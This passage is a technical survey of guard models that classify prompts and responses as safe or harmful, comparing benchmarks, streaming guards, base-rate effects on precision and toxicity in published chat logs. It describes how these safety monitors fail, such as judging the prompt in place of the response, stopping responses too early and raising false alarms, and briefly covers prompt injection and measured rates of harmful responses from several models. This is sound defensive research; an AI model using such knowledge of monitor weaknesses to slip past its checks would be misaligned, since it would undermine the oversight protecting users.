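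A guard model takes time to write an explanation, and a large one is slow to give even a short verdict. The guard in *GLiGuard*, from May 2026, has only 0.3 billion parameters and generates no text. Its input lists every possible label beside the text, and the model scores all the labels at once, so it can check the prompt, the response, 14 categories of harm and 11 kinds of jailbreak together. For short texts it took 26 milliseconds, compared with 426 milliseconds for the largest Qwen3Guard.

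LR-Guard, a recent guard described in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026), checks prompts but not responses. It internally compares a harmless reading of the prompt with a harmful one, and writes out its reasoning only on request. On *ToxicChat*, it scored an F1 of 84% when trained on *ToxicChat* and about 70% when trained on Aegis 2.0 or WildGuard's data, so even an elaborate design evidently depends on training labels that match the test.

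HaloGuard uses separate guards for prompts and responses, whereas Llama Guard uses a single model for both. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes the prompt guard, whose two versions average 90.9% and 92.1% on seven tests. *HaloGuard 2.0* (November 2026) adds a response guard that runs after the prompt guard.

### Are responses harder to judge?

*GLiGuard* has the most convenient comparison of recent guards, with F1 scores for seven of them on five tests of prompts and four tests of responses. SafeRLHF is unusually hard for most of the guards, so the last column shows the average of the other three response tests.

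| Guard | Parameters (billions) | Prompts | Responses | Responses without SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 82.5% | 70.8% | 80.3% |
| WildGuard | 7 | 88.0% | 82.4% | 88.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 27 | 69.6% | 66.5% | 71.2% |
| NemoGuard | 8 | 84.6% | 75.9% | 82.0% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 | 89.4% | 69.3% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 | 88.7% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| GLiGuard | 0.3 | 87.7% | 82.7% | 82.1% |

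All seven guard models scored lower on responses than on prompts, by between 3 and 20 points. But without the SafeRLHF dataset, the gap nearly disappears for Qwen3Guard, and WildGuard and ShieldGemma score higher on responses. Only PolyGuard-Qwen and GLiGuard still score more than three points lower on responses.

Some of the prompt tests may also be too easy. Nandwana and colleagues describe HarmBench as containing only harmful or adversarial prompts. If all of its prompts are harmful, a guard that flagged everything would score 100% on them, and Qwen3Guard did score 100%. HarmBench also includes responses, some of them safe, which such a guard would wrongly flag.

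*HaloGuard 2.0* compares the two tasks more closely, on the three tests that label both prompts and responses. For guards of the same size, responses were harder to judge on all three. However, one of the three was HarmBench, and the scores for prompts and responses came from two different guards, so the difference between the tasks may not fully explain the gap. On a different set of tests, Sreedhar and colleagues found that WildGuard did slightly better on responses (84.1%) than on prompts (82.5%).

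Responses are therefore probably somewhat harder to judge, but nobody has measured the difference well. The table gives clearer evidence that a guard that judges one well may not judge the other well. PolyGuard-Qwen ranked first of the seven on prompts but sixth on responses, so a developer who chose a guard by its prompt scores could get one that judges responses poorly.

### SEA-SafeguardBench

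Guard models do even worse when the language or culture is unfamiliar. *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a three-part benchmark, tests 20 models and four commercial moderation services in English and seven South-East Asian languages: Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese.

The general part has 600 prompt-response pairs from three existing collections, including Aegis 2.0 and WildGuard's data. The researchers machine-translated the pairs, and native speakers then rewrote the translations to sound natural.

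For the second part, native speakers wrote their own prompts about local subjects in pairs, one safe and one harmful prompt on the same subject. One harmful prompt is a request for a post claiming that Thailand's sky lantern festival doesn't disturb flights. This part has no responses.

The third part concerns things that people in each country shouldn't do. The researchers put them into prompts such as a request for a newsletter telling people in Myanmar that they may touch Buddhist monks without permission. GPT-4o wrote the responses, and the researchers discarded its refusals. Four annotators labelled each prompt and response as safe, sensitive or harmful. The annotators didn't always find the supposed taboo offensive; for example, they labelled the prompt about monks safe.

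On the general part, AUPRC was on average 0.057 lower in the South-East Asian languages than in English, for both prompts and responses. Burmese and Tamil were the hardest. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 scored 0.921 on responses in English and 0.772 on the same responses in Burmese. The scores are comparable across languages because the pairs and their labels were the same in each.

The researchers also told three general-purpose models to consider the culture of the country in question. This raised AUPRC on local-language prompts by 0.073 for a model trained on a large amount of South-East Asian text, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did slightly worse with the instruction. To follow a policy on respecting local taboos, a guard model also needs knowledge of those taboos.

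#### The "sensitive" label

A "sensitive" message might upset some people without being harmful. The annotation guide's example is a request for help with a letter to the King of Thailand that criticises the government. Messages also received this label when the annotators reached no majority.

Most guards can output only "safe" or "harmful", so the researchers had to classify sensitive messages as one or the other. They counted sensitive prompts as safe because such a prompt does no harm by itself and the system can still answer it carefully. To be cautious, they counted sensitive responses as harmful, since the user will read them.

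That is a reasonable policy for running a system, but it makes the two sets of scores hard to compare, because AUPRC depends on the base rate, which the policy lowers for prompts and raises for responses. The next table shows the effect on Llama Guard 3's scores for the English versions of the third part. The columns for random guessing are calculated from the paper's label counts.

| | Prompts, random guessing | Prompts, Llama Guard 3 | Responses, random guessing | Responses, Llama Guard 3 |
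|---|---|---|---|---|
| With sensitive messages | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Without them | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.58 |

Llama Guard 3 appears to be better at judging responses when the sensitive messages are included, but much better at judging prompts when they are left out. The guard is the same in both rows, and only the choice of messages differs.

The paper nevertheless concludes that responses are inherently harder to classify because they are longer, more complex and more dependent on context. Those reasons are plausible, but the AUPRC scores can't establish this. The prompt averages include the second part of the benchmark, which has no responses and was the easiest part for most guards. Even so, Qwen3Guard averaged higher on responses (0.816) than on prompts (0.795).

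#### Harmful responses to safe prompts

The researchers also examined which mistakes Llama Guard 3 made. They divided the pairs into four types, corresponding to exchanges A to D, and recorded the guard's verdicts on both the prompt and the response.

| Prompt and response | Like exchange | Llama Guard 3's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, safe | A | 87% correct on both |
| Safe, harmful | B | Over 99% wrong on at least one, often calling both safe |
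| Harmful, safe | C | 41% called both safe, 4% called both harmful |
| Harmful, harmful | D | 25% called both safe, 16% missed only the response, 4% missed only the prompt |

Most of the pairs in the second row look nothing like exchange B, so the row is weak evidence that the guard almost never notices when a system answers an innocent question harmfully. The paper concludes that the guard underestimates the risk of such responses, but by its own label counts, annotators had labelled both the prompt and the response "sensitive" in 830 of the 866 pairs. To get such a pair right, the guard had to call the sensitive prompt safe and the equally sensitive response harmful, without having been told to treat the two differently.

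Annotators labelled the prompt safe and the response harmful in only 18 of the 866 pairs. Sixteen of those appear to be two English pairs, each in eight languages. The 99% is therefore mainly evidence that Llama Guard 3 doesn't flag sensitive responses. It provides very little evidence about whether the guard would catch a plain insult after a harmless question.

The threshold may have made the result worse, since Llama Guard 3 achieved its best F1 at about 0.1, well below the usual 0.5. But a lower threshold might not change the verdict on many sensitive responses, because the guards the researchers examined tended to score sensitive messages as either clearly safe or clearly harmful. Gemma 3 had the opposite fault and flagged too much.

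#### Hiding the prompt

Finally, the researchers tested how much the prompt affects the judgement of the response. Llama Guard 3 judged each prompt as before, but judged the response without seeing the prompt. The percentages below count only mistakes made after the guard had correctly flagged the prompt.

| Llama Guard 3's mistake | With the prompt | Without the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a safe response to a harmful prompt | 4% | 1% |
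| Misses a harmful response to a harmful prompt | 16% | 26% |

Hiding the prompt made the guard less likely to flag responses to harmful prompts. This reduced false alarms, but the guard also missed more harmful responses. Hiding safe prompts made little difference.

The paper calls this a shortcut, meaning that the guard flags the response because the prompt was harmful instead of analysing the response closely. The false alarms fit this explanation. So do some of the harmful responses that the guard caught only with the prompt, since most responses in this benchmark are recognisably harmful without it. But a prompt can also help legitimately, by clarifying what a vague response refers to, and the test can't separate the two effects.

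Exchanges C and D show why hiding the prompt isn't a general solution. In C, the insult in the user's message might lead a guard to flag the system's objection to it. In D, the guard's input must include that same insult because the meaning of "I agree with you!" depends on it. Detoxify and Perspective had the same difficulty with DiaSafety, whether or not their input included the user's message.

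Which mistake is more common in use depends on how often harmful prompts lead to harmful responses. In the benchmark, they do about two-thirds of the time, so hiding the prompt would prevent about 37 false alarms and cause about 230 more misses. But in Mishra and colleagues' collection, at least 93% of the responses to malicious prompts were safe. If Llama Guard 3 made mistakes at the same rates there, hiding the prompt would prevent about 28 false alarms and cause about 7 more misses per 1,000 such responses.

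A better solution would be to train the guard on harmful prompts that are each paired with several responses, some safe and some harmful. The guard could then not predict the correct label from the prompt alone and would have to use the response. The safe responses should include objections, such as the one in exchange C, as well as refusals, because a guard trained with refusals as the only safe replies to insults may not recognise an objection as safe.

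## Why a harmful prompt need not lead to a harmful response

In exchanges C and D, the user sends the same insult, but only one of the responses is unsafe. A filter that blocks the insult would prevent both the unsafe response and the safe one. Whether the filter is worth using depends on how often harmful prompts would otherwise receive safe responses. Mishra and colleagues measured this by sending the same prompts to seven language models.

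### One label for the prompt, another for the response

Let *p* be a prompt and *m* the model that responds to it. The prompt label, *y*ₚ, depends only on *p* and is 1 if the prompt is malicious and 0 otherwise. The response label, *y*, is 1 if the response complies with a malicious intent and 0 otherwise. It depends on both *p* and *m*, so the same prompt can have *y* = 1 for one model and *y* = 0 for another.

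A guard estimates *y*ₚ if it reads only the prompt, and *y* if it also reads the response. A developer who uses a prompt-only guard to prevent harmful responses is substituting *y*ₚ for *y*, which works only if the two usually match.

Strictly, *y* depends on the particular response. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so a model that refuses a request once may grant it if asked again. Mishra and colleagues collected one response per model for each prompt.

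### Seven models and 6,000 prompts

Of the 6,000 prompts, 3,178 were labelled "malicious" in their source collections. The rest were harmless, and many were ordinary requests from Chatbot Arena. The seven models belong to the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and have between 2 and 27 billion parameters. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged the responses. The researchers dropped 56 prompt-response pairs for which it gave no clear label, leaving 41,944. On the 1,050 pairs that two people also labelled, its labels matched one person's 95% of the time (kappa 0.83) and the other's 93% of the time (kappa 0.67).

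Prompt and response labels agreed on only 50.46% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.06. These rounded counts follow from the paper's totals.

| | Harmful response | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompt | 1,500 | 20,700 |
| Harmless prompt | 50 | 19,700 |

Almost all the disagreement comes from malicious prompts that received safe responses. A malicious prompt was still more than 20 times as likely as a harmless one to get a harmful response. Kappa is low despite this because the two labels have very different base rates. 53% of prompts were malicious and 3.7% of responses were harmful, so kappa would have been only about 0.065 even if every harmful response had followed a malicious prompt. The kappa of 0.06 therefore means that prompt labels greatly overestimate how many responses will be harmful, not that the two labels are unrelated.

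The prompts that drew harmful responses varied by model. At least one model responded harmfully to 509 prompts, but all seven did so to only 18. Another 43 drew harmful responses from all three Gemma models and no others, probably because models in one family share training data and methods. The share of harmful responses ranged from 1.5% for the larger Qwen model to 6.2% for the largest Gemma. This share varies even more among other small models. *SafeTune* (2026) gave four models of at most 1.5 billion parameters the same prompts, all designed to draw harmful responses, and the share ranged from 2.9% to 46.7%.

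Labelling errors may exaggerate the differences between models. In the checked sample, the judge labelled 163 responses harmful. The stricter of the two people labelled only 103 harmful and, based on the agreement rates, rejected about 69 of the judge's 163. If a prompt draws no harmful responses but the judge mislabels one as harmful, the prompt appears to have succeeded against a single model. Of the 509 prompts, 159 were counted as succeeding against exactly one model, some of them probably because of such errors.

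### False alarms per 100,000 exchanges

To find out how much seeing the response helps classifiers, Mishra and colleagues trained five of them on prompts with their responses, then tested each one with and without the response. In the test, 3.56% of exchanges had a harmful response.

Take DeBERTa, a detector originally built for prompt injection. With the prompt alone, its recall was 61.0% and its precision 46.5%:

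3,560 × 0.610 ≈ 2,170 harmful responses caught

2,170 / 0.465 ≈ 4,670 flags, of which about 2,500 are false alarms

When it was also given the response, its recall was 75.5% and its precision 64.4%, so it would catch about 2,700 harmful responses and raise about 1,500 false alarms. The same calculation gives the following figures for all five, rounded to the nearest hundred.

| Classifier | Caught, prompt only | False alarms, prompt only | Caught, with response | False alarms, with response |
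|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 2,200 | 2,500 | 2,700 | 1,500 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 2,400 | 2,800 | 2,700 | 1,700 |
| LAYA | 2,200 | 2,400 | 2,500 | 1,700 |
| WildGuard | 2,100 | 2,200 | 2,700 | 2,000 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3,000 | 39,600 | 3,100 | 1,000 |

Llama Guard had learned to rely on the response and flagged nearly half of everything without one, so its 39,600 false alarms shouldn't be treated as typical of checking prompts alone. For the other four, adding the response reduced false alarms by 9% to 41% and increased the number of harmful responses caught by 13% to 29%, which is worthwhile but a much smaller improvement than Llama Guard's.

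A classifier that reproduced the original prompt labels perfectly would do worse than any of these four classifiers. On the whole collection, it would flag about 53,000 of every 100,000 exchanges, and about 49,400 of those had safe responses. The four classifiers avoided most of these false alarms without seeing the response, because they had learned from response labels which kinds of malicious prompt tend to get harmful responses.

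### Reasons to discount the result

Most of the "malicious" prompts (2,658 of 3,178, or 84%) were prompt injections, meaning text intended to override a developer's instructions to a system, rather than requests for anything harmful in the ordinary sense. The other 520 came from a collection of plainly harmful requests. An injection might tell a translation assistant to write a poem instead, and a system that obeys has malfunctioned without harming anyone. That prompt and response count as a disagreement between the labels, even though neither label is wrong. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the two meanings of "malicious" differ, but their 50.46% figure combines them.

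They also trained no classifier on prompts alone, which might do better than a classifier trained with responses that are then hidden at test time. Pooling seven models also made the task harder. A classifier that flagged exactly the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one model would catch every harmful response, but its precision would be only 43%, because each of those prompts drew harmful responses from three of the seven models on average. A company that runs one model could avoid this limit by training a prompt classifier on that model's own failures.

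Blocking a prompt that would have received a safe response doesn't always deprive the user of anything. *SafeTune* found that the two models with the fewest harmful responses often just said they couldn't help. If the system blocks the prompt and gives its own stock refusal instead, the user loses nothing and the system saves computation. The user loses something only when the safe response would have been useful, and Mishra and colleagues didn't count how many were.

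#### Human labels and larger models

A Microsoft study, *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), avoids several of these problems. It used 1,250 prompts that trained annotators had written to cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm at different levels of severity. GPT-4 answered 289 of them and GPT-5.1 the other 961, with content filters switched off. People then rated prompts and responses separately, on a scale from 0 (safe) to 3 (high severity).

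Of the 854 harmful prompts, 89% received a less severe response. One prompt, rated at the highest severity for hate, called the system "disgusting" and added a slur against disabled people. GPT-5.1 replied that it was there to help and invited the user to explain what was wrong. A user who sends an insult like this isn't asking for anything, so a safe response is easy to give.

The next table compares the two studies, counting any severity above 0 as harmful.

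| | Mishra and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts labelled harmful | 53% | 68% |
| Harmful responses to harmful prompts | 7% | 13% |
| Harmful responses to safe prompts | 0.2–0.3% | 8% |
| Agreement between prompt and response labels | 50% | 38% |
| Kappa | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The labels therefore differ even without prompt injections, small models or a machine judge. But both studies used prompts selected to include many harmful ones, so neither agreement rate applies to ordinary traffic.

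The studies differ most in what follows a safe prompt. Under Mishra and colleagues' narrow rule, an innocent question can hardly lead to a harmful response, whereas Hu and colleagues rate the content itself. One of their prompts stated that the thumbscrew was an early modern torture instrument. The response explained how it crushed fingers and broke bones, and the annotators rated it medium for violence, though many people would consider it a good answer. Of the 141 harmful responses, 32 followed safe prompts, and a filter applied only to prompts would have missed all of them. But 29 of those 32 were of low severity and none was of high severity.

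Hu and colleagues also note that the responses labelled hateful tended to be rebuttals that engaged with the hateful wording. By that standard, the objection in exchange C could count as harmful. Under the stricter definition used for the four exchanges, probably fewer than 13% of the responses to harmful prompts would be unsafe.

#### Disagreement over the prompt label itself

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also finds that prompt labels vary more between collections than response labels do. It suggests that some annotators label borderline prompts safe because they trust the system to answer safely, while others want to block any risky prompt before the system answers. When the researchers counted as unsafe the prompts that Qwen3Guard labelled "controversial", its largest version scored an F1 of 91% on one collection and 69% on another. When they counted them as safe, the scores were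 76% and 81%. On responses, the same change moved its F1 by at most about six points. So prompt and response labels disagree partly because annotators make different guesses about how a system will handle a doubtful request.

A guard that can judge responses doesn't have to guess from the prompt whether the response will be harmful. Hu and colleagues had GPT-5 grade prompts and responses using a written scale. It found 92% of the harmful labels on prompts but only 48% of those on responses, and most of its flags on responses were wrong. Nearly half of its errors on responses involved educational or explanatory text. In a further test of six models, Grok 4 responded harmfully to 27% of harmful prompts and gpt-oss-120b to 7%, but these figures are only a rough guide because the same grader labelled the responses.

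### Checking before, during or after the response

A system that checks prompts doesn't have to generate responses to the ones it blocks, and it has less text to check. In the Microsoft study, the median prompt had 21 tokens and the median response 221. A system that checks full responses must either make the user wait for the whole text or show the text and withdraw it if it fails the check.

Most assistants display their responses as they write them, so a check partway through could stop a harmful response early. Mishra and colleagues tested how much of the response a classifier needs by giving it the first 10%, then 20%, and so on. With 30% of the response, the five classifiers reached about 85 to 95% of the AUPRC they achieved with all of it. Llama Guard's AUPRC rose from 0.05 with the prompt alone to about 0.78 with 30% of the response and 0.885 with the full response.

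A classifier can often reach a verdict early because refusals tend to start with something like "I can't help with" and compliant answers with "Sure! Here is how". But four of the classifiers reached 55 to 72% of their full AUPRC from the prompt alone, so the headline figure overstates how much the first third of the response added.

A working monitor also faces two difficulties that this test didn't include. The final length of a response isn't known while it is being written, so the monitor can't check at the 30% mark and would have to check at fixed points, such as every 50 tokens. Each check is also another chance to raise a false alarm, whereas the test scored each length separately.

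Checking a response repeatedly as it is generated can greatly increase false alarms. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained ordinary detectors on complete responses and then ran them after every new token. The share of harmless responses flagged rose from 7% to 37% for the largest detector and from 3% to 9% for the smallest. A few checkpoints would cause fewer false alarms than a check at every token, but Mishra and colleagues didn't run their monitor from start to finish, so they can't say how many safe responses it would cut off.

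### Guards that read token by token

Streaming guards are trained to judge incomplete text. *FreoStream* (2026) formally defines the task as labelling each new token safe or unsafe, given the prompt and the response so far, and then either letting the model continue or blocking it. A streaming guard can therefore make two errors that a full-response guard can't. It can interrupt a response that would have remained safe, or stop a harmful one only after the user has read the harmful part.

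#### Finding where the harm starts

Training such a guard requires labels that show where the harm begins, and people find it hard to agree on the exact word. As a shortcut, Li and colleagues used a language model to mark the harmful sentences, then counted every noun, verb and adjective in them as harmful. The Qwen3Guard team had several models continue each unsafe response from many points. They labelled a token as the start of the harm if at least 85% of the continuations from there were unsafe or controversial and a separate model classified the text up to that point as unsafe.

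Guards rarely stop a response because of one suspicious token. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard stops it after two in a row. Li and colleagues' monitor stops it after *k* harmful tokens, which need not be consecutive. As they raised *k* from 1 to 10, precision rose from about 84% to 98% and recall fell from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a low *k* for a children's service, where missing harmful content is worse, and a higher one for customer service, where interruptions annoy people.

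#### How early and how accurately they stop

Both guards did well in their developers' tests. Li and colleagues' monitor reached a macro-F1 above 95% after processing 18% of the response on average. The streaming Qwen3Guard scored about two points below the full-response version. In nearly 86% of 813 responses, it first flagged the sentence where people had said the harm began. It was slower when the text included the model's written reasoning, catching about 67% of cases within 128 tokens.

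Stopping an unsafe response early saves computation as well as reducing users' exposure to harmful text. *SentGuard* (2026), which checks after each sentence instead of each token, shortened unsafe responses by an average of 64 to 451 tokens, depending on the test.

But a guard can also stop a response too early. For *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 responses. Li and colleagues' monitor and the largest streaming Qwen3Guard both tended to stop before that token, apparently because they reacted to individual keywords. This is compatible with the 86%, since a flag several words early can still fall in the right sentence. Stopping early does no damage when the response is harmful, but reacting to keywords also causes false alarms on safe responses about the same subject. *FreoStream* lists the blocking of sensitive but harmless content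 among the main weaknesses of streaming guards.

Fang and colleagues' alternative needs no labels for individual tokens. They take an ordinary full-response guard and use a sparse autoencoder to separate its internal activity into thousands of distinct features. They then find the 32 or so features that best distinguish unsafe text from safe text, and the system stops when those features become active enough. Its F1 averaged 84.3% over three tests of responses, against 77.0% for the best streaming rival. Nearly all of that lead came from one test, SafeRLHF, and on another test it scored lower than the rival.

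#### Judging the prompt by mistake

A streaming guard can also judge the prompt instead of the response, as Llama Guard 3 is suspected of doing. *HaloGuard 2.0* tested this with 332 prompts, each paired with a safe response and with an unsafe one that turned harmful partway through. The first version of the guard flagged only the unsafe response in 13.9% of the pairs, both responses in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe response, which would surely have happened in some pairs if the guard had been judging the responses poorly. On the unsafe responses, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began.

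The training data explains this, because almost 98% of the unsafe responses in it were harmful from the first token. The guard could therefore do well by judging the prompt and ignoring the response. To address this, the developers trained a copy of the guard on about 106,000 new responses. Each safe response was paired with an unsafe one to the same prompt, and about half of the unsafe responses began harmlessly. The developers then averaged the copy's parameters with the original's. These steps raised the average F1 from 72.8% to 83.6% and cut false alarms by 38%.

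In an earlier round of the same work, the average of the two had a better overall F1 than the copy alone, but it caught only 47.6% of mid-response harms at the right time, compared with 72.6% for the copy. Developers who choose a guard by F1 may therefore get one that is worse at stopping a response in time.

The same confusion between prompt and response can affect tests of guards. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the internal activity of the model writing the response, so it needs no second model. It slowed responses by 2.3% in one test, compared with 79% for a streaming Qwen3Guard and 217% for WildGuard run every eight tokens. On one set of harmful requests, it raised an alarm within 64 tokens for 64% of the answers from one model, compared with 11% for Qwen3Guard. The paper treats more alarms as better, but the test records only whether the requests were harmful, not whether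 the answers were. If the model refused many of the requests, some of those alarms were false, and Qwen3Guard may have been correct to raise fewer.

*AERIC*'s test on DiaSafety is more informative because it uses response labels. It measured AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random unsafe response above a random safe one. Guessing would score 0.5. The monitor scored 0.71 or 0.72, depending on which model it was applied to, and Qwen3Guard scored 0.68. Neither was trained on DiaSafety, and both were far from reliable on responses that are harmless on their own.

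#### Short insults

Offensive responses, such as "They are all stupid" or "I agree with you!", can be so short that they end before a guard that waits for several harmful tokens can act. For this reason, the English guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* stops a response after one token if it is at least 97.5% confident, or after two in a row at 70%. Its multilingual version needs three. Neither guard is meant to catch the insult in exchange B, because their policy treats a rude response as safe unless it also helps someone do harm.

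Mishra and colleagues and *HaloGuard 2.0* both suggest holding back the first few words of a response until the first check, so that the system doesn't show the start of a bad one. If the response is a one-line insult, this delay is long enough to check all of it.

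## How often each side is flagged and what mistakes cost

Researchers mostly test guards on prompts and responses chosen because many were harmful. Conversation logs come closer to showing how much a detector would flag in everyday use. The May 2026 version of *ShareChat* has 142,808 conversations with five services from April 2023 to October 2025. Users had published links to these conversations, and the researchers found the links through the Internet Archive.

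### Which side looks worse depends on the detector

The researchers checked the messages with OpenAI's moderation tool and with Detoxify. The table gives the share of messages that each one flagged.

| Service | Users, OpenAI | System, OpenAI | Users, Detoxify | System, Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2.8% | 2.9% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| Claude | 2.7% | 3.1% | 5.6% | 6.4% |
| Gemini | 3.8% | 3.7% | 4.3% | 1.3% |
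| Grok | 4.0% | 6.3% | 5.2% | 3.7% |
| Perplexity | 1.3% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| All | 2.9% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 1.6% |

OpenAI's tool flagged system messages slightly more often than user messages, while Detoxify flagged user messages more than twice as often. The choice of tool can therefore change which side looks worse. The researchers suspect that the tools are calibrated differently for the way users and assistants write. Their Detoxify figures cover only about 73% of the collection, because Detoxify doesn't support every language.

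Counting conversations instead of messages changes the order again, and both tools flag users more often than systems. OpenAI's tool flagged at least one user message in 6.8% of conversations and at least one system message in 5.8%. Flagged system messages must be concentrated in fewer conversations. This is clearest for Claude. Detoxify flagged 6.4% of Claude's messages, but they came from only 4.8% of its conversations. The collection has just 946 conversations with Claude, so a few long ones could account for its high rate.

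OpenAI's tool flagged a user message in 6.8% of conversations, a system message in 5.8%, and at least one of the two in 9.4%. It therefore flagged both sides in 6.8 + 5.8 − 9.4 = 3.2% of conversations and only the system in 5.8 − 3.2 = 2.6%. A filter that applied this tool only to user messages would have missed that 2.6%, which is 45% of all conversations with a flagged system message.

OpenAI's tool flagged a slightly larger share of system messages than user messages, but system messages are also much longer. They average 1,115 tokens, compared with 135 for user messages, so each has about eight times as much text that could trigger a flag. Per million tokens, the tool flagged about 215 user messages and 29 system messages.

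### Comparison with WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

Two older collections provide a comparison. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) gave people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to have their conversations published, and collected about a million conversations between April 2023 and the end of April 2024. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from the Vicuna demonstration and Chatbot Arena, which Zeng and colleagues later used to study mistreatment.

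| Collection | Users, OpenAI | System, OpenAI | Users, Detoxify | System, Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareChat | 2.9% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| WildChat | 6.1% | 5.2% | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (sample) | 3.1% | 4.1% | | |

*ShareChat* describes its conversations as less toxic than those in the older collections. The difference from WildChat is large, but for user messages the difference from LMSYS-Chat-1M is too small to mean much. Zhao and colleagues calculated the LMSYS-Chat-1M figures from only 1,000 examples. Zeng and colleagues found that the tool had flagged 3.65% of user messages in all the English conversations.

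None of these collections shows what people write in private. Visitors to Chatbot Arena were testing models. WildChat's users didn't need an account, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) warns that heavy users are overrepresented among them. ShareChat's users chose what to publish, so they probably left out conversations that embarrassed them and may have shared others because the system had said something shocking.

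The rates also depend on the model. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, OpenAI's tool flagged users in 23% of conversations with the largest Vicuna model and the model itself in 22%. For Llama 2 Chat, which had much more safety training, the figures were 2.8% and 0.2%. In WildChat, the tools flagged the system's messages more often than users' messages in April and May 2023. This reversed after June, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an update of OpenAI's models.

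A flagged message isn't necessarily offensive. About 89% of the user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged in WildChat were sexual, and a request for erotic fiction counts the same as an insult. The tools used on WildChat also missed a lot. At least one flagged 10.5% of user messages, but they agreed on only 3.7%. When the researchers read messages that only one tool had flagged, they judged most of those flags correct.

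### Do toxic users cause toxic responses?

*ShareChat* averages the toxicity scores of the user's messages and of the system's messages in each conversation, then compares the two averages using Spearman's correlation, which is based on rankings and equals 1 if the conversations come in the same order on both sides. The correlation ranges from 0.45 for Perplexity to 0.66 for ChatGPT with Detoxify's scores, and from 0.45 to 0.63 with OpenAI's. The paper concludes that more toxic users "elicit" more toxic responses.

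The correlation can't show whether one side provoked the other. Averaging removes the order of the messages, so a conversation in which the system insulted the user first would look the same as one in which the user started it. Both sides may also score highly because of the subject. A user who asks about a murder trial and a system that answers accurately will both use violent words.

Most messages score close to zero, so much of the ranking probably reflects small differences between harmless conversations. Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves and gives more weight to extreme ones, was only 0.30 for ChatGPT with Detoxify. For Claude, though, it was higher than Spearman's, so this doesn't explain the result for every service.

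Quotation can also raise both scores. If a user pastes in a hateful article and asks for a summary, the system may have to repeat some of it. To avoid counting pasted text as abuse, Zeng and colleagues ignored matches in the middle of messages longer than 800 characters. This removed 22 to 25% of the flags for profanity, insults, threats and sexual pressure.

Reading the conversations in order gives better evidence. Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, took 500 conversations with high toxicity scores from LMSYS-Chat-1M and traced what led to the most toxic message in each. Usually the user had demanded toxic text or strongly invited it. Very rarely, the system produced it without any prompting. Other cases fell in between. For example, one user asked for funnier names for a company making newsreels about the Battle of Midway, and the system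 suggested "Sink the Japanese".

This supports the view that users cause most toxic responses, at least from the lightly restricted models of 2023. But asking for toxic text is different from being rude to the system. Dinan and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about rudeness because they chose which messages to send. Their tools flagged far more of DialoGPT's replies after offensive messages.

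### Why precision falls in ordinary traffic

Suppose a detector catches 90% of offensive messages and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If *b* is the share of messages that are offensive, then:

precision = 0.9*b* / (0.9*b* + 0.02(1 − *b*))

The table applies this to 10,000 messages at three base rates.

| Source of the base rate | Offensive | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
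| Mistreatment of the system, as estimated by Zeng and colleagues: 0.9% | 90 | 81 | 198 | 29% |
| System messages flagged by OpenAI's tool in ShareChat: 3.2% | 320 | 288 | 194 | 60% |
| Conversations in which Xu and colleagues had workers provoke a chatbot: 40% | 4,000 | 3,600 | 120 | 97% |

As in the earlier example of 1,000 messages, the detector stays the same and only the base rate changes.

Treating the 3.2% flag rate as the true share of offensive messages is a simplification. If the detector in this example flagged 3.2% of messages, only (0.032 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02) = 1.4% would be offensive. With a false-alarm rate of 3% instead of 2%, the figure would be about 0.2%. Correcting ShareChat's rates this way would require knowing how often each tool was wrong on those conversations.

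The same drop occurs with real guards. Islam and colleagues trained one version of LR-Guard on WildGuard's data and tested it on two collections of prompts.

| Test | Harmful prompts caught | Safe prompts wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's test data | 87% | 6.1% | 92% |
| *ToxicChat* | 91% | 5.3% | 57% |

LR-Guard made fewer mistakes of both kinds on *ToxicChat* than on WildGuard's test, yet its precision was much lower. These figures imply that about 44% of the prompts in WildGuard's test were harmful, compared with 7% in *ToxicChat*. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports almost the same fall in precision, from 92% to 56%, for the earlier guard that LR-Guard learned from. If only 0.9% of prompts were harmful and LR-Guard's error rates on *ToxicChat* stayed the same, its precision would be about 13%.

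When 0.9% of messages are offensive, a detector that catches 90% of them can wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,100 harmless messages if it is to reach 90% precision. A test with 1,000 harmless messages is too small to show whether a detector meets that limit. In provoked conversations, even the harmless messages come from people trying to draw out something offensive, so the false-alarm rate measured there may not carry over to ordinary conversations.

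Developers can partly correct for this in training. *TWGuard* (2026) describes a guard for Taiwanese users, trained on data in which 7.2% of the examples were unsafe, the same share as in the real data its developers had collected. It had higher precision and raised fewer false alarms than a version trained on balanced data, but it caught slightly fewer unsafe messages.

### Harmless messages that guards flag

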